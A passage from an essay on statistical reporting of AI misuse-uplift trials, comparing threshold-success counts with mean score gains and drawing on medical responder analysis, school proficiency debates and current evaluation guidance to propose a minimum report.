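(10/20) × (9/19) ≈ 0.24

This *P* value comes from a one-sided Fisher's exact test, and the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level. For Model X, a one-sided *t*-test comparing average scores, allowing for unequal spread, gives a *P* value of about 0.01. Anyone who looks only at significance would conclude that Model X matters and Model Y doesn't, which is the wrong way round if 80 is the right threshold.

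Having the same ten people work under every condition, as in the original example, wouldn't help. Two people went from failure to success and nobody went the other way, which would happen by chance one time in four.

A confidence interval is more informative than a statement of whether the result was statistically significant. The difference in success rates is 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −11 to +51. The trial is therefore compatible with no effect, but also with a model that gets an additional half of its users over the threshold, so the result is not reassuring. In discussing its GPT-4 trial, OpenAI warned against relying only on statistical significance and noted that 100 participants were enough to detect only very large effects.

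A developer wants to know how likely the model is to be dangerous given the results, and a Bayesian estimate gives that probability. It starts from a prior, which states how probable each success rate was before the trial, and updates it with the data. With a flat prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, there is an 89% probability that Model Y raises the success rate and a 68% probability that it does so by more than 10 percentage points.

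A flat prior gives too much weight to high success rates for a task that hardly anyone can do. Under a prior with an expected success rate of about 5% in either arm, the probability of some increase barely changes, at 88%, but the probability of an increase above 10 points drops to about 27%. A trial this small can't establish the size of the effect, so a Bayesian report should give the result for at least two priors, including one that a sceptic would accept.

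### Estimating crossings from every score

A count uses only one fact about each person. Fitting a curve to all the scores and reading off the share above the threshold uses much more. With a normal curve, the estimated share above a threshold *T* is

*p* = 1 − Φ((*T* − *m*) / *s*)

where *m* is the arm's mean, *s* is its SD, and Φ gives the share of a standard normal curve below a point. If scores really are normal and the threshold is two SDs above the mean, counting takes about 2.5 times as many people to reach the same precision. At three SDs, it takes about 12 times as many.

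The price is an assumption about the tail, where there are few scores or none to check it.

| Estimated share reaching 80 | Internet only | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Normal curve, separate spread for each arm | 3.7% | 4.8% | 6.8% |
| Normal curve, one spread for all arms | 2.7% | 17.2% | 3.3% |

Analyses of averages often assume that all arms have the same spread. Here that assumption makes Model X look five times as dangerous as Model Y, because with a fixed spread the arm with the higher average always has the higher estimated success rate. The estimate then adds no information beyond the mean score gain. Letting each arm have its own spread puts the models in the right order, although it estimates Model Y's success rate at 7%, about a third of the observed 20%. The true rate could well be 7%. Still, this estimate of how many people score above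 80 depends partly on people who scored 12 and 18, and there is no clear reason why it should.

Ordinal regression is a less demanding alternative because it uses the order of the outcomes, such as the furthest stage each person reached, and does not assume a normal distribution. Snapinn and Jiang say that one standard version, the proportional odds model, will typically have considerably more power than splitting people into two groups by outcome. The model assumes that the treatment multiplies the odds by the same factor wherever the cut-off lies. This assumption fails badly for Model X, whose odds ratio against the internet is 9.3 at a cut-off of 50, 4 at 60 and 2.3 at 75. A single ratio would therefore exaggerate Model X's benefit to the best participants.

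Hong and colleagues fitted several Bayesian models to Active Site's results and published the comparison. The models gave broadly similar estimates of the effect for a typical task but different estimates for individual tasks. Such estimates are best presented this way, beside the raw count and with the result under at least one other assumption.

### What medicine learned about responders

Drug trials often turn a measurement into a yes-or-no outcome by calling patients "responders" if they improve by at least a set amount. Snapinn and Jiang argue that trials should usually avoid this as the primary analysis, because it reduces statistical power and most cut-offs are arbitrary. For example, a 5% cut-off for weight loss puts a patient who lost 4.9% of their weight in a different group from one who lost 5.1%.

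A less familiar objection to responder analysis is that it doesn't show whether an effect is large enough to matter, although people adopted it partly for that purpose. The significance test still only checks whether the difference is zero, so a rise from 10% to 10.5% would be significant in a large enough trial. To show that an effect is large enough to matter, researchers have to specify in advance the smallest effect that would matter and compare the result with it. The same applies to a developer that counts successes in a misuse trial.

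Snapinn and Jiang recommend first testing whether there is any effect, using whichever analysis has the most power, and then judging its importance from the mean difference and from response rates at several cut-offs. In a misuse trial, though, a developer should look at the successes even if the first test isn't significant, because Model Y would not show a significant effect on either measure.

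The word "responder" can mislead, since it suggests that the treatment caused the improvement. If 30% of patients respond to a drug and 30% to a placebo, the drug probably did nothing. In an uplift trial, a report of "two successes with the model" likewise means little without the number of successes in the control arm.

They do allow an exception where a particular value has enormous consequences, for example because doctors use it to decide on surgery. The line between a weapons plan that works and one that doesn't is another such case, provided there is evidence that the cut-off is correctly placed. In draft guidance quoted by Snapinn and Jiang, the US drug regulator wanted "empirically derived evidence" for any definition of a responder.

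For example, *Responder analysis for neuropathic impairment and quality-of-life assessment* reports results at several thresholds on a measure of nerve damage, from a trial of inotersen, a drug for a hereditary nerve disease. Depending on the threshold, 64% to 86% of patients on the drug counted as responders, compared with 27% to 46% on placebo, and the difference was significant at every threshold. Readers can therefore accept that the drug did better without agreeing on a threshold. With Models X and Y, the answer changes with the threshold, and a report should make that just as clear.

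The inotersen cut-offs were set from the spread of the patients' scores, a method that wouldn't be good enough for a misuse trial. A cut-off one SD above the average, for example, would move whenever the participants changed, even though whether a plan works doesn't depend on who else took part.

### What schools learned about proficiency

Schools in the United States have had the opposite experience, because the No Child Left Behind Act made the share of "proficient" pupils the main number. *The problem with “proficiency”* (Ho, 2008) criticised this reliance on a single cut-off, which can distort both trends and gaps between groups. Ho's examples from Arizona and Alabama, described earlier, show that changing the cut score can reverse a result. In a five-pupil example from the Albert Shanker Institute's *A Below Basic Understanding Of Proficiency*, the number of proficient pupils rises from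 two to three while the average score falls.

Eduwonkette (2008), in *When Measuring Achievement Gaps, Beware the Proficiency Trap*, argues that the No Child Left Behind Act has distorted how people measure differences between groups. She distinguishes pupils' absolute skills from their standing relative to others, which matters when they compete for the same university places. Attackers don't compete with each other, so only absolute skill matters for misuse, and that favors a threshold.

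The lesson from schools is to publish more than one measure. The American Institutes for Research (AIR, 2021) recommends a set of tools that make up for one another's limits. It says the proficient share shows clearly how many pupils are above a cut score at one moment. It also warns that this measure is even more misleading when scores aren't normally distributed, which it says is most of the time.

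### What current guidance asks for

Recent guidance covers most of what a reader needs, but no single document covers all of it.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* expects the mean and the maximum to be the most informative results in most cases, the maximum because a single dangerous output could do great harm. It also asks for a measure of uncertainty and encourages, but does not require, a plot of the full distribution. Developers following it must say which results would have changed their conclusion and whether they registered this beforehand. These rules would also suit an uplift trial, though the standard focuses on tests of models working alone. When people take part, the maximum depends on the best participant as well as the model, so the trial should report the control arm's maximum too.

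*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* is a better fit because it covers trials on people. It recommends fixing in advance one primary outcome and the size of effect that would matter in practice. It also recommends reporting effects in the original units with intervals, planning comparisons by baseline skill, checking in a pilot whether scores pile up at the top or bottom of the scale, and sharing anonymised data for each participant. With that data, readers could calculate nearly every row of the table above. The guidelines are for AI trials of any kind, so they don't cover critical failures.

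It recommends a limit of *P* < 0.005 for new claims about what AI causes, to stop false positives from misleading a young field, but this limit would do harm in small misuse trials. With ten people per arm and no successes in the control arm, seven people with the model would have to succeed to meet it, instead of five under the usual *P* < 0.05. The document also recommends treating *P* values as a continuous measure of evidence and reporting them exactly, which is much better advice for a safety test.

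*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) asks developers to report in their system cards the scores of people alone, of the AI alone and of the two together, along with uplift ratios and confidence intervals. The AI-alone score is useful because it can suggest how much more skilled users might get out of a model. In Zhang's trial, models often did better alone than novices did with them, so more skilled users could presumably have got more out of them. But the list doesn't include how many people reached a threshold, and a ratio of averages would make Model X look far worse than Model Y.

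*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports the difference in average ratings for every stage of a plan, separately for technical and operational quality, which shows where in the plan a model helps. Amazon found material uplift only in the radiological domain, where the lowest average estimate of the chance of delivery was 23%. After adding safeguards, Amazon retested the model and found that it no longer exceeded the criteria. This comparison is convincing only because both tests used the same criteria.

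The 23% is still an average. It could mean that every plan had about a one-in-four chance of working, or that about a quarter of the plans were almost certain to work and the rest had almost no chance. The expected number of successes is the same either way, but a developer who finds several plans that are almost certain to work should act immediately. The distribution of the experts' estimates would show which is the case.

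### A minimum report

Five items would let a reader see both the mean score gain and the threshold-crossing probability:

1. The success threshold, fixed before the trial, and the reason for it.
2. The number of people in each arm and the number who reached the threshold, with an interval for the difference.
3. Every score in each arm, or a cumulative plot if there are too many to list.
4. The same results by starting level, measured before participants got access to the model.
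5. The number of critical failures in each plan and the number of plans with none.

The average isn't on the list because anyone can calculate it from the scores, but there is no reason to leave it out of the report. The headline for Model Y could be: "Two of ten people with the model reached 80, against none of ten with the internet (difference 20 percentage points, 95% interval −11 to +51). Average scores were 40.8 and 38.9."

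The reason for choosing a particular threshold is the hardest item to report. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues that the definition of uplift should be based on an explicit model of the risk. For written plans, researchers could do this by asking experts who don't know the scores to judge which pilot plans would work, then setting the threshold at the score that best separates those plans from the rest. For a harmless laboratory task, they can observe which plans succeed, which is better than relying on expert judgment.

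When a result depends on two plans, readers also need to know whether the graders agreed about them. If the two plans deserve exactly the 83 and 86 they got, and grading errors have an SD of 5 points, a new grader would score at least one of them below 80 about a third of the time. Amazon called in an extra expert whenever two graders differed by more than a set amount, and a developer could also call in one for every plan near the threshold.

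Existing reports come fairly close to this minimum. Hong and colleagues published completions per arm with intervals, progress at every step, and results both for all participants and for those who attended nearly every session. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave the size of each arm, the average number of critical failures, and the number in the best protocol, and said that all but two protocols had at least four critical failures. Listing the failures in each of the 12 protocols written with Mythos Preview would have taken one more line and let outsiders check how unevenly the failures were spread, instead of assuming that every participant was equally likely to make them.

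### Secrecy, small samples and convenient thresholds

Concern about helping attackers is a good reason to withhold tasks, rubrics and plans, but developers can publish a list of scores, which contains none of these. OpenAI kept its tasks and rubric secret and still published its pass counts and raw data. *STREAM (ChemBio)* also accepts a shortened or redacted rubric.

An attacker could still learn from the results for each stage where the model is most useful, and a report that two people succeeded could attract others to try. A developer can replace the stage names with letters, give the full version to a government institute, and delay the public version until safeguards are in place. If a trial has only three chemists, their colleagues may be able to work out who scored what, so the report may have to give starting levels in broad bands to protect participants' privacy.

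A trial with ten people is too small to compare subgroups. According to *Principles and Guidelines*, testing whether an effect differs between groups takes about four times the sample needed to detect the effect itself. Hong and colleagues had 153 participants but tested for such differences only in cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the harder tasks. Reports of small trials should therefore list results by participants' starting level without drawing conclusions from them.

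Listing the counts helps later, when somebody combines several trials. If three trials each found two successes out of ten with a model and none out of ten without, none would be significant alone. But if the model had no effect, the chance that all six successes would fall in the AI arms is about 0.24³, or 0.013. Results can be combined this way only if the trials used similar tasks and thresholds and reported their counts, not just "no significant difference".

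The most serious objection is that a developer can choose a threshold to get the answer it wants. A developer that wanted to play down Model Y could pick 75, where Models X and Y tie, or 90, which nobody reaches. Fixing the threshold in advance prevents this only if someone outside the developer can confirm the date. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks only that developers state whether they registered such conditions, but in its sample text a developer shares them with the British and American government institutes before testing begins. Publishing every score also helps, because readers who distrust the threshold can apply their own.

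A threshold set in good faith sometimes turns out to be wrong. *Principles and Guidelines* asks researchers who change an outcome after seeing the data to report both the original and the revised analysis. If new experts reviewed the example and concluded that any plan scoring 78 or more would work, one person would succeed with only the internet, one with Model X and two with Model Y. Model Y's increase would be half as large as under the original threshold, and Model X would still add no successes.
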